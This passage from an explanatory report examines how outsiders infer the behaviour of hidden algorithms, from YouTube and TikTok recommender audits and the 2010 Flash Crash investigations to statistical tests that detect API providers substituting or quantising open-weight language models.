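Research on YouTube had produced similarly conflicting results. Test accounts that followed the site's recommendations received increasingly partisan or conspiratorial videos. But records of real people's browsing showed that they mostly reached extreme videos in other ways, such as through links on other websites. In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) asked why an algorithm that favours extreme content would not drive people to watch it.

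The simulation had 600 users and 600 videos on five topics, from far left to far right. The two extreme topics appealed strongly to a few users and hardly at all to the rest. The recommender used *collaborative filtering*, which suggests videos that people with similar viewing histories have watched. In each round it offered a user 20 videos, and the user picked one.

Users who picked recommendations at random, as a simple test account might, saw increasingly extreme content wherever they started. For those who started with one far-right video, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to about 17% in 20 rounds. Users who picked according to their own tastes watched less extreme content, on average, than they would have chosen from the full catalogue without a recommender.

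A rough calculation shows why the picking rule matters. Suppose 3 of the 20 suggestions in every round are far-right. An account that picks at random has a 96% chance of watching at least one far-right video in 20 rounds. Once it has watched one, the system starts matching it with far-right viewers and suggesting more far-right videos from their histories. A person who finds far-right videos one-fiftieth as appealing as the others has only about a 7% chance of watching one, so the system rarely makes that match.

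The simulation shows that the two sets of findings can be compatible, but not that YouTube works this way. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues tried only one set of parameters and kept the simulated users' tastes fixed, so the simulation couldn't test whether recommendations gradually make people more extreme.

### Counterfactual bots

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tested the real system by combining test accounts with real histories. Their histories came from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing the research company Nielsen had recorded. The main experiment worked as follows:

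1. Take 120 consecutive videos from one person's history.
2. Have four bots, each logged in to its own account, watch the first 60. YouTube now has the same evidence about all four.
3. Have one bot, the control, watch the next 60 videos that the person actually watched.
4. Have the other three choose their next 60 from YouTube's recommendations alone. One always takes the top video in the sidebar, one picks at random from the sidebar, and one picks at random from the homepage.
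5. Score every video by the political leaning of its channel, and subtract each recommendation-following bot's average from the control's.

The researchers ran this for 125 histories, 32 from people who watched mostly centrist news and 93 from people who watched far-right channels to varying degrees. For the centrists, the four bots watched similar material. For the far-right viewers, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the person had, and the gap was wider for people who had watched more far-right videos. Each extra far-right video in the first 60 added about 0.003 to the gap for the bot that took the top sidebar video, so 30 extra would add about 0.09, slightly more than the partisanship scores' standard deviation of 0.08. But individual videos varied a great deal, and the regression explained only about 5% of the variation in the gap.

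A second experiment measured how quickly YouTube stops recommending far-right videos once a user stops watching them. Bots first watched the videos in a far-right user's history, then those in a centrist's. Far-right videos almost vanished from the sidebar after about 30 centrist videos. On the homepage, a few still appeared after 90, and they kept appearing for longer if the bot had watched more far-right videos.

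Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that what people watch mostly reflects their own preferences, and that YouTube's recommendations, if anything, have a moderating effect. The experiment is good evidence against the claim that YouTube pulled people who simply followed its suggestions towards the extremes. The gap stayed almost constant over the 60 videos and did not show the steady drift seen in Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' simulation.

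The comparison with bots is weaker evidence that YouTube contributed little to what the far-right viewers watched. Suppose the sidebar offers 19 moderate videos and one far-right one, and a viewer always clicks the far-right one. A bot that picks at random will watch mostly moderate videos, so the method attributes the difference to the viewer's preference. But YouTube recommended every far-right video the viewer watched, and the viewer might not have found them otherwise. YouTube may also have helped form the viewer's tastes before the recorded history began.

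The results apply to desktop use in early 2023. YouTube had changed its algorithm in 2019 to reduce recommendations of borderline content, and nobody outside the company can rerun the experiment on the earlier version. The bots went through months of viewing in two or three days, which may have affected the recommendations.

### What test accounts can still answer

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues argue that test accounts are of limited use for measuring how common radicalisation is, unless the accounts choose videos as real people do. But many audits instead test how a system responds to a particular behaviour. Kaplan and colleagues, for example, used copied TikTok accounts to show what can happen when someone who has been avoiding a topic starts watching videos about it again. That finding doesn't depend on how many people do so.

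Sometimes it is enough to show that a behaviour occurs at all. If the law forbids a platform to show minors ads based on profiling, one well-documented case is a violation even if most minors never see such an ad. Behaviour that is rare among users can also involve many people. TikTok has more than a billion users, so if one in 10,000 behaved like a particular test account, that would be over 100,000 people. Donated histories from a few hundred volunteers would probably include none of them.

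But the answer may hold only for the exact behaviour tested. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) describes five months of attempts to reproduce earlier studies with test accounts. Small changes in an account's topics or actions could alter the results. The accounts' GDPR files also suggested that TikTok's recommender may have ignored some of their deliberate actions, such as likes or follows. Auditors could then conclude that liking a video has no effect when TikTok had only ignored the bot's likes. Solarova and colleagues note that a platform may also treat long-established accounts differently from new ones like theirs. Replaying real histories, as Hosseinmardi and colleagues did, reduces this problem but requires detailed records from real users.

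## Cases in which the truth came out later

Few of the studies described so far have been fully checked, because the companies kept their records private. In some other cases, a guilty plea, a lawsuit, published code or a company's own report later revealed part of what a hidden system had done. The longest dispute over such a case is about a few minutes of trading in May 2010.

### The Flash Crash

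On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and then largely recovered within about 20 minutes, though no news explained the swing. The fall was sharpest in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. It lost 3% between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m. New York time, then another 1.7% in 15 seconds. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where the contract trades, stopped trading for five seconds, and prices soon turned upward. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture went from about $40 to one cent and back in four minutes.

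Freedom to Tinker's *Did a denial-of-service attack cause the flash crash?* quotes an early explanation from Nanex, a company that sells market data, based on public records. Nanex had found cases of one exchange publishing up to 5,000 quotes for a single stock in one second, and hundreds of cases of more than 1,000 on 6 May. It argued that this traffic had delayed the New York Stock Exchange's published prices. In a falling market, out-of-date prices look higher than those elsewhere, which could have attracted a rush of selling. Nanex called the practice "quote stuffing". The only motive it could think of was to gain a little time over rivals, who would have to process all the quotes while the sender could ignore its own.

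Nanex measured the delays at up to 24 seconds, and the exchange confirmed that its price reports had lagged, according to aiCIO's *NYSE Confirms Price Reporting Delays That Contributed to the Flash Crash*. The evidence that quote traffic caused the crash was much weaker. Nanex searched earlier days for a similar pattern and found a close match on 28 April, when a burst of quotes came about half a second before a burst of selling and a sudden drop in prices (quoted in Wall Street On Parade's *Flash Crash Report Raises Flags on Quasi Stock Exchanges*). But a search for matches doesn't show how often such bursts occur without a drop in prices. That must happen very often, since there were hundreds of bursts on 6 May and only one crash.

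Nanex also suspected coordination because someone sold $125 million of E-mini contracts at 2:42 p.m. and more than $100 million of exchange-traded funds changed hands almost immediately afterwards. Financial Planning's *Data Firm Blames High-Frequency Traders for Flash Crash* reports that exchange executives put the gap at 25 milliseconds and said ordinary fast trading could explain it. Later measurements showed that orders on NASDAQ that day typically began to respond 7 or 8 milliseconds after a price change in Chicago, so 25 milliseconds left plenty of time for an unconnected firm to react.

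### One large sale

On 30 September 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published their staff's findings, which rejected the quote-stuffing theory. Most of the trading firms the staff interviewed bought data directly from the exchanges, so delays in the public feed would not have affected those firms' decisions. Varma (2010), in *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing*, objected that this ignored ordinary investors, who might have sold in a panic because the Dow Jones index on their screens was still falling after the market had turned.

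The regulators instead traced the crash to one sale in an already nervous market. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The regulators' report did not name the company, but the press widely identified it as Waddell & Reed (CNNMoney (2010)). According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the company's algorithm was set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

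Under this rule, the algorithm's own sales can lead it to sell more. Suppose that 10,000 contracts are traded in one minute, so the algorithm sells 900 in the next. High-frequency traders buy them and then, wanting to hold as few as possible, trade them back and forth among themselves. If volume rises to 30,000, the algorithm sells 2,700, although no new investor has bought any. The regulators described a roughly similar sequence, in which high-frequency firms built up about 3,300 contracts and then sold about 2,000 of them aggressively between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m. (FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*).

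Misunderstood Finance (2010) reproduces a statement in which CME objected that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume during the sale. CME had an interest in defending its market, and the comparison with volume isn't decisive either way, because high-frequency traders can generate a lot of volume without holding anything for long.

To clear its name, Waddell & Reed gave Nanex its trading records, which Barclays certified as authentic. Nanex concluded from them that most of the selling came after the crash, as prices recovered. It also found that the algorithm stopped completely when prices fell sharply. Nanex now blamed the firms that had bought the contracts and resold them in bursts of 2,000 or more. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, replied that the fund's sale was only one event in a chain, but the first (aiCIO).

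The two sides disagreed less about timing than it might seem, because the fund could have sold enough before 2:41 to leave high-frequency traders overloaded even if it sold little during the steepest fall. But they disagreed about the algorithm's rule. A program that ignores price doesn't stop because the price drops, so either the regulators' description was incomplete or Nanex misread the pauses.

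### The orders that never traded

In April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. American authorities accused him of *spoofing*, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, in order to mislead other traders. The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015) describes how his program worked on 4 May 2010, two days before the crash:

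1. Just after noon in New York, with the best ask at 1172.50, the program offered four blocks of 600 contracts at 1173.25, 1173.50, 1173.75 and 1174.00, all within two thousandths of a second.
2. Whenever the market price moved, the program moved all four blocks with it, so that they stayed at least three price steps above the best ask. Other traders could see them, but nobody was likely to reach them. It moved each block 152 times.
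3. After 12 minutes, it cancelled everything. None of the 2,400 contracts had traded.

Traders who saw so many contracts for sale might expect the price to fall and sell their own. While the program was on, Sarao typically sold contracts and bought them back at a lower price. When he turned it off, he bought contracts and then sold them as the price rebounded. He repeated the cycle 31 times that day and made $876,823.

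On 6 May, the program ran continuously from 12:17 to 2:40 p.m., with orders that grew from 3,000 to 3,600 contracts. They made up 20–29% of all visible offers to sell, and by the end nearly equalled all visible offers to buy.

The 2010 investigation had missed this. Andrei Kirilenko, a former CFTC chief economist who worked on the official report, told Bloomberg that its analysis of the futures market had relied mainly on completed transactions. An order appears in transaction records only if it trades. On 6 May, the program changed its orders more than 81,000 times, but only 81 of its contracts traded, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). That is about one in every 70,000 E-mini contracts traded that day. Sarao also made genuine trades totalling 62,077 contracts in just over two hours, but in a list of transactions he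 would look like any other busy day trader.

CME had the missing records, since it stored every order. It had warned Sarao about his cancelled orders as early as 2009, and contacted him on the day of the crash. Yet Bloomberg reports that the case began with an outsider. Hagens Berman, the law firm that represented this anonymous whistle-blower, says he had spent hundreds of hours analysing data. *Disrupting the world* (Elwes, 2020), a review of Liam Vaughan's book on the case, credits a junior employee at a Chicago trading house with spotting Sarao's patterns. This was probably the same person.

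CME's public feed showed only the total number of contracts waiting at each of the ten best buy prices and ten best sell prices, with no names. Sarao's program would still have been conspicuous to someone who looked at orders. His layered orders averaged 504 contracts, while other traders' orders averaged seven, and moving several of his orders together would have changed the totals at several prices at once.

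The pattern alone would not have proved Sarao's intent. Fast traders cancel most of their orders, as the NASDAQ records showed, and a patient seller might also keep offers a little above the market. His emails gave the CFTC better evidence. A trader who wanted to sell would have welcomed the market approaching his order, but in June 2009 Sarao had asked for help programming a "cancel if close function", which would withdraw an order if that happened.

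Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. He also agreed to give up about $12.9 million in profits and pay a civil penalty of $25.7 million. In January 2020, a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, partly because he had helped prosecutors with other cases (Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020)).

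### What the full order book showed

Sarao's guilt did not settle whether he had helped cause the crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, investigated this using the orders the official study had left out. They bought CME's record of all ten visible price levels, timed to the millisecond, and compared the number of contracts on offer with the number buyers wanted.

The record showed a large surplus of sell orders before the crash. Buy and sell orders looked fairly balanced at the four prices nearest the market, and the surplus was further away, roughly where Sarao's program put its orders. But similar surpluses had appeared without a crash on several days in late April and early May, when he was also active.

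They then estimated how such a surplus affects prices by measuring price changes in the five seconds after a change in the balance of orders, on 34 days between April 2010 and August 2011. An extra 2,400 contracts for sale at the fourth to seventh price levels was associated with a fall of 0.0135 *basis points* (a basis point is a hundredth of 1%). In the crash, the price fell about 500 basis points, some 37,000 times as much. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they excluded the day of the crash. A second model, which followed the effect for about two minutes, also gave very small estimates.

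Aldrich and colleagues concluded that Sarao's orders were highly unlikely to have caused the crash. The timing also fits poorly with a simple version of the government's case. The CFTC said that prices usually rebounded when Sarao turned his program off, but on 6 May the steepest fall began about a minute after he turned it off. However, he was still placing and cancelling other large sell orders by hand until 2:45.

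Their estimate is an average over mostly ordinary days, and a surplus might matter more when buyers are already leaving. Sarao's orders also stayed in place for over two hours, while the models covered only two minutes. The paper acknowledges that some algorithms may have been watching the distant price levels, and that nobody can now rule out that his orders drove other traders away. Terrence Hendershott, a finance professor who gave evidence for the CFTC, had found that large imbalances at these levels affected later prices.

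The paper found the official account of the fund's sale consistent with the data. In its simulation, two fast traders interact with an agent that represents everyone else. When that agent took half of the turns, 53% of runs ended in a crash. Adding selling pressure like the fund's raised the share to 68%. So a large sale can make a crash more likely, but in this model a thin market often crashes without such a sale.

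The order records also showed that from 2:42:45 p.m. somebody was reporting off-exchange trades in a large S&P 500 fund late, and that the delay grew steadily. Neither the regulators nor the prosecutors had described this. The rules did not require a "late" flag until a trade was 90 seconds old, so for three and a half minutes the public feed jumped between current and old prices. Price gaps of more than 50 cents within a quarter of a second occurred 878 times that day, and no more than once on any other day in the sample. The market turned upward only when the late reports paused, about 15 seconds after CME had reopened. Fast traders may have withdrawn because they no longer trusted the prices, or the crash may have caused the delays by overwhelming whoever was reporting the trades. The first explanation is close to Nanex's original idea that bad data worsened the crash, but it involves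 no deliberate flood of quotes.

We now know that Sarao ran a spoofing program, how it worked and what he wanted from it, but the cause of the crash is still disputed. In his settlement, Sarao admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance of orders, but he couldn't have known why thousands of other traders sold. His confession, though strong evidence about his own program, is therefore weak evidence about its effect on the market. The orders, trades and emails also can't show what would have happened on 6 May without him or without the fund's sale.

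### Odd eighths on NASDAQ

An earlier dispute about NASDAQ involved a rule that people followed, not a program. In the early 1990s, American share prices moved in eighths of a dollar. Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, examined the quotes that dealers posted for 100 actively traded NASDAQ stocks. For 70 of them, including Apple, dealers almost never used an odd eighth such as $20⅛ or $20⅜. If the bid and the ask are both on even eighths, the gap between them is at least 25 cents. An investor who bought and then sold 1,000 shares at those prices would lose at least $250 to the dealers, compared with $125 if the gap were one eighth.

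Quotes for comparable stocks on the New York Stock Exchange used every eighth of a dollar. Christie and Schultz tested other explanations, such as differences in trading activity, and none accounted for the pattern. They raised the possibility that the dealers were tacitly colluding, but quotes alone could not prove it.

Newspapers reported the finding in late May 1994. A second paper that year, by Christie, Harris and Schultz, showed that almost at once dealers in Microsoft, Amgen, Cisco and Apple began using odd eighths and the gaps between bid and ask fell by nearly half. This was evidence that high costs had not kept the gaps wide, because a newspaper article should not have changed those costs.

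The Justice Department then obtained recordings of traders' phone calls. In 1996, it brought a civil case against 24 firms, alleging that they had followed a common quoting convention and pressured traders who broke it. The firms settled without admitting wrongdoing and agreed to let monitors listen to some of their traders' calls. Investors' lawsuits ended in settlements of about $1 billion. Christie and Schultz had therefore identified the rule correctly, and the recordings supported their suspicion about its purpose, although no trial tested that suspicion.

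### Project Nessie

Outside researchers seem to have missed an Amazon pricing algorithm called Project Nessie. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and 17 states sued Amazon in September 2023, and a less redacted version of their complaint, released that November, described the algorithm. According to the complaint, Nessie predicted which products other shops would reprice if Amazon raised its own price, then raised Amazon's prices on those products and kept them high when rivals followed. The FTC alleges that Nessie brought in more than $1 billion in extra profit, and that Amazon switched it on and off at least eight times between 2015 and 2019.

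Amazon replied that the FTC had grossly mischaracterised Nessie. The company said it had designed the tool to stop its price matching from pushing prices unsustainably low, and had scrapped it years earlier because it didn't work as intended.

The two accounts differ mainly on Nessie's purpose, and a program that raises a price when it predicts that rivals will follow could serve either purpose. In 2024, the judge allowed most of the case to go ahead, and the court later scheduled a trial for February 2027. No court has yet ruled on whether Nessie was illegal.

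Chen and colleagues' Amazon study, whose second crawl took place in 2015, looked for sellers who followed someone else's price. But Nessie allegedly raised a price first and waited for others to follow. To detect that, a researcher would have needed to record which price rose first for many products, and to notice that Amazon led more often in some months than in others.

### X's published code

Twitter, now X, published much of its recommendation code in March 2023. The code ranked posts by predicting what a user would do with each one and adding up the predictions with different weights. A predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like. Posts from paying, verified accounts also got a boost, which was larger among the author's own followers.

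The code is partly consistent with Efstratiou and colleagues' explanation that right-leaning accounts did better because of verification, agitating content and attention from Musk. It explicitly boosted verified accounts, and its heavy weight on replies could favour posts that provoke people. It also had labels for Democrats, Republicans and Musk. Twitter said it used these labels only to collect statistics, and soon removed them.

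The release couldn't show whether the company had favoured Musk. In February 2023, the month those feeds come from, the newsletter Platformer reported that engineers had multiplied the scores of Musk's posts by 1,000, which Musk disputed. The code published six weeks later contained no such multiplier, but the company could have removed it by then or left it out of the release. Outsiders also couldn't check that the company ran the code it published.

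In January 2026, X published a newer version of its code, in which a model based on xAI's Grok does most of the ranking. The company said it had removed every hand-written feature. This code is a poorer source of ground truth than the earlier version, because the ranking now depends mainly on what the model has learned, and X did not publish the weights it gives to the model's different predictions.

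### When users say a chatbot has got worse

In August and September 2025, many users complained that Claude, the AI model made by Anthropic, had got worse. Some suspected that the company was saving money by serving a weaker version at busy times. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) confirmed the decline but gave a different explanation. It described three overlapping bugs:

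- From 5 August, the system sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of those requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.
- From 25 August, a faulty setting on some servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, or obvious errors into code.
- A change made at about the same time exposed a compiler bug, which sometimes made the system overlook the most likely next token.

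Anthropic said that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. The first bug also explains why users disagreed with each other. Once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too, so some people repeatedly got poor replies while others noticed nothing.

Users noticed the change before Anthropic understood it. Anthropic admitted that its evaluations had not captured what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. But complaints alone are a poor test, because people also complain when a model hasn't changed, and nobody has counted those false alarms.

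In a second episode, users who thought Anthropic had cut back its model's thinking turned out to be partly right, although the model's weights had not changed. In April 2026, Anthropic reported on complaints about Claude Code, its programming tool. In March, it had deliberately lowered the tool's default reasoning effort to make replies faster. A bug had also made the tool repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning, and a new instruction to write less had reduced the quality of its code. Anthropic reversed all three changes and said that its API was unaffected. In both episodes, the account of what happened comes from the company whose conduct was in question.

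### How the inferences compare

The table keeps the conclusions used so far and adds *cause*, meaning what produced the event that outsiders noticed. A dash means that the outsiders drew no clear conclusion or that the question doesn't apply.

| What outsiders said | What emerged | Presence | Change | Rule | Cause | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanex: floods of quotes delayed prices and set off the Flash Crash | The exchange confirmed delays; regulators rejected them as the cause | Delays confirmed | – | – | Unproven | Unproven |
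| SEC and CFTC staff: one large sale set off the crash | The seller's records raised doubts; Sarao's orders came to light | Right about the sale, missed Sarao | – | Disputed | Disputed | Right: a hedge |
| Whistle-blower: someone was manipulating the E-mini | Emails and a guilty plea | Right | – | Broadly right | Disputed | Right |
| Christie and Schultz: dealers avoided odd eighths, perhaps by collusion | Recorded calls, and settlements without admission | – | Right: dealers stopped after publicity | Right | Supported | Supported |
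| Researchers: Amazon's prices followed rivals' | The FTC alleged a program that led price rises | Missed Nessie | Missed | Missed | – | Disputed by Amazon and the FTC |
| Researchers: X favoured verified and agitating accounts, and Musk | Partial code, published later | Right | – | Partly supported | – | Unsettled |
| Users, 2025: Claude got worse, perhaps to save money | Three bugs, according to Anthropic | – | Right | – | Wrong | Wrong |
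| Users, 2026: Claude Code was thinking less | A deliberate cut in effort, a bug and a new instruction | – | Right | – | Partly right | Partly right |

The regulators are a borderline case, because they could interview traders and demand records that other outsiders could not.

These cases are not a random sample, so the proportion of correct answers in the table is not an accuracy rate. Companies mostly open their records after a lawsuit, a public scandal or a fault serious enough to need explaining. A wrong suspicion about an innocent firm rarely leads to disclosure, so the sample probably contains too few false alarms. It also leaves out hidden programs that nobody suspected and no court exposed. Nessie, for example, is in the table only because the FTC obtained Amazon's internal documents.

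## Statistical tests of models served through an API

The users who complained about Claude in 2025 had only their impressions as evidence. A program can gather stronger evidence by sending a model hundreds of prompts and comparing the replies with those of a reference copy. Most of this research concerns *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download. Many companies sell access to the same models, and a company can cut its costs by quietly answering some requests with a smaller model or by *quantising* the original, which means storing its weights with fewer bits. An auditor who has downloaded the original weights can check for both.

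### Comparing two sets of replies

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) had the auditor send the same prompts to the API and to a local copy of the model, then test whether the two sets of replies could have come from the same source. A language model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so replies to the same prompt vary even when nothing is wrong. As with the twin accounts on TikTok, the auditor has to check whether replies differ more between the two sets than within each set.

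Gao and colleagues measured how similar two replies are by counting the positions at which they match. The test then combines three averages:

$$D = s_{RR} + s_{AA} - 2s_{RA}$$

Here *s<sub>RR</sub>* is the average similarity between two replies from the reference, *s<sub>AA</sub>* between two replies from the API, and *s<sub>RA</sub>* between one reply from each. Suppose two reference replies match at 30 of their first 100 characters on average, two API replies at 40, and a mixed pair at 25. Then *D* is 30 + 40 − 2 × 25, or 20. If the API were running the same model, all three averages would be about 30 and *D* would be close to 0. To find out how large *D* can get by chance, the auditor can shuffle the labels "reference" and "API" among the replies many times and recalculate *D* each time.

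The researchers first tried the test on models they had altered themselves, using 25 prompts that each asked the model to continue a Wikipedia passage. With ten replies per prompt, the test's median power was 77.4% against quantised versions and versions with a *watermark*, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as coming from a particular provider. In summer 2024 the researchers used the test to audit 31 endpoints (each is one provider's service for one model) at nine companies offering Meta's Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit. Eleven of the endpoints differed from the weights Meta had published.

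Replies from Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from those produced by Meta's weights about as much as replies from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. This doesn't show that Perplexity had swapped the model, because the replies from its version seemed less varied, and a company could get that effect from the genuine weights by changing a setting.

A dishonest provider might also notice that someone is sending the same prompt ten times, and send those requests to the genuine model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, avoided this by sending each prompt to the API only once:

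1. Take 100 ordinary prompts from real conversations. Send each one to the API once and to the local copy 100 times.
2. At every position in a reply, find where the chosen token comes in the local model's ranking of possible tokens. Average the logarithms of these ranks to get a score for the reply.
3. For each prompt, find where the API's reply falls among the 100 local replies when they are sorted by score.
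4. Test whether the 100 resulting positions are spread evenly from lowest to highest.

If the API is running the same model, its reply to each prompt is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order, so about ten of the 100 replies should be in the top tenth. If 30 are, the API's replies contain unusual words too often.

This test was usually more powerful than Gao and colleagues' test at detecting models quantised to 4 bits. Neither could reliably detect the 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, two other open-weight models. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, also found that Gao and colleagues' test had a power below 0.2 against quantised versions of smaller models. Such a small difference may not matter to most users, but quantisation can still save the provider money.

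Tests can also flag trivial differences. One service offering Mistral left out the space at the start of each reply, which moved every character by one position, and the character-matching test flagged the service in every audit. When Zhu and colleagues put the space back, the test flagged it in 21% of audits.

### Allowing for honest differences

Providers configure the same model differently and often don't document how. A higher *temperature* makes the model pick unlikely tokens more often, and a *repetition penalty* makes it reuse words less often. Many providers also add a default system prompt, which can change the wording of every reply. The null hypothesis is therefore composite: the endpoint is running the advertised model in any one of many permitted configurations.

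Gao and colleagues allowed for two levels of numerical precision by flagging an endpoint only if it differed from both. A test that allows for many more configurations risks never flagging anything. Mei, Tian and colleagues recalibrated adapted versions of both earlier tests to allow for a wide range of settings in *API-TAIL* (October 2026). With 200 requests, neither test ever caught a provider that replaced 10% of its replies.

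The API-TAIL method relies on a difference between changing a setting and swapping the model. Changing a setting tends to shift all the replies together, whereas swapping the model for one request in ten produces a few odd replies among many normal ones.

The auditor begins by running the claimed model over each reply to see how surprising its tokens are. A token's *surprisal* is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a token with probability 0.9 has a surprisal of 0.11 and one with probability 0.1 has a surprisal of 2.30. The score for a reply is

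$$z(T)=\frac{\sum_t \left(s_t-H_t\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

where *s<sub>t</sub>* is the surprisal of the token at position *t*, and *H<sub>t</sub>* and *σ<sub>t</sub>*² are the average and variance of surprisal that the claimed model would produce at that position at temperature *T*. A typical reply from the claimed model scores about 0.

In an invented example, a reply has 20 tokens, and at each position the model picks a likely token with probability 0.9 and an unlikely one with probability 0.1. The model picks two unlikely tokens per reply on average, so a reply with two scores 0. A reply with seven scores about 3.7, and fewer than one in 200 of the model's replies would contain seven or more.

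Suppose an honest provider runs the model at a temperature of about 1.6, which raises the unlikely token's probability to about 0.2. If the auditor assumed a temperature of 1, about 17 of 200 honest replies would score above 3. API-TAIL instead tries every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one at which the scores of all the replies sum closest to zero, which here would be about 1.6. At that temperature, a reply needs ten unlikely tokens to score above 3, and again fewer than one honest reply in 200 would have them.

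If another model wrote 20 of the 200 replies, those 20 raise the fitted temperature only slightly. In one of Mei and colleagues' experiments, it rose from 0.50 to 0.57. The other model's replies therefore still stand out, and the auditor counts the replies that score above 3.

Penalties and system prompts change replies in ways that no single temperature can reproduce, so even an honest endpoint may produce a few high scores. To decide how many to allow, the researchers ran the claimed model themselves in 16 to 19 permitted configurations and simulated 2,000 honest audits of each. For each configuration, they found the number of high scores that no more than 5% of these audits exceeded. They set the threshold at the highest of these numbers, which was between 5 and 8 replies out of 200, depending on the model and reply length.

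The results depend heavily on which configurations are permitted. Qwen's developer applies a penalty on its own service, so if the permitted set had excluded penalties, the test on short replies would have flagged the developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits.

### Results on real endpoints

Mei and colleagues measured false-alarm rates on 26 endpoints that they considered honest, 17 offering Qwen3.8-27B and nine offering Gemma-4-31B. They judged honesty from the providers' documentation and a short check that each endpoint obeyed the temperature setting, so they couldn't rule out that some were cheating. The highest rate was 0.069.

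To measure power, they mixed real replies from substitute models with replies they had generated from the genuine model. The table gives the power with 200 requests when 10% of the replies came from the substitute. Short replies had up to 30 tokens and long ones up to 400.

| Claimed model | Substitute | Short replies | Long replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside provider | 0.33 | 0.69 |
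| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Power was at least 0.69 in 13 of the 16 settings. The other three involved Qwen3.6-27B, the previous version of the claimed model. With 400 requests, power rose to 0.62 and 0.71 on short replies. On long replies from the developer's own service, it stayed at zero, and it did not exceed 0.07 even when a quarter of the replies came from the substitute. Qwen3.6-27B was much easier to detect when an outside provider served it, so the test's power depends on both which model is substituted and how it is served.

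One provider, which Mei and colleagues left out of the 26, openly adds its own system prompt to requests. The test flagged it in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones, although the permitted configurations included a default system prompt. Some endpoints that used 4-bit weights passed on short replies but failed up to about half of the audits on long ones. Whether these count as false alarms depends on what a provider may do while still advertising the model under its original name. Someone has to settle that before the audit, because it can't be decided statistically.

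### How many accusations would be correct

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 endpoints substitute a cheaper model for some requests, and that an audit has a power of 0.69. It catches about 14 of the 20. The number of honest endpoints it accuses depends on the false-alarm rate:

| False-alarm rate | Cheating endpoints flagged | Honest endpoints flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 14 | 2 | 88% |
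| 0.069 | 14 | 68 | 17% |
| 0.10 | 14 | 98 | 12% |

API-TAIL's highest false-alarm rate for Qwen on long replies was 0.002, and it allows a rate of up to 0.10 at any honest endpoint. The rate of 0.069 came from one Gemma endpoint, and no other endpoint had a rate above 0.035, so a real survey would probably do much better than the second row suggests.

An auditor would do better to follow up on the flagged endpoints with a different kind of test than to repeat the audit. If false alarms happened only by chance, a second independent audit at a false-alarm rate of 0.10 would clear about 88 of the 98 honest endpoints. But an honest endpoint with an unusual configuration tends to fail every time, as the one with its own system prompt did.

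The proportion of flags that are correct also depends on how many endpoints cheat. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of unofficial resellers in which 45.8% of 24 endpoints failed an identity check. If 458 of the 1,000 endpoints were cheating, about 85% of flags would be correct even at a false-alarm rate of 0.10. The survey's identity check can also produce false alarms, so the true share of cheating endpoints could have been lower.

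### System prompts and tool choices

Wang and colleagues measured how often system prompts lead to false accusations. They compared each of five open-weight models with itself, changing only the system prompt, which was a single space, "You are a helpful assistant", or a customer-service instruction of about 50 tokens. The weights never changed, so every flag was a false alarm. Gao and colleagues' test flagged 10 of the 15 comparisons, and Zhu and colleagues' test flagged 8. With only the single space as the prompt, Gao and colleagues' test flagged three of the five models.

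Hidden additions to the prompt seem to be common. An auditor can look for them by comparing the API's token count with the number the model's official format should need. When Wang and colleagues did this for 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, the counts differed for 44% of them. One version of Llama 3.2 3B used 25 extra tokens.

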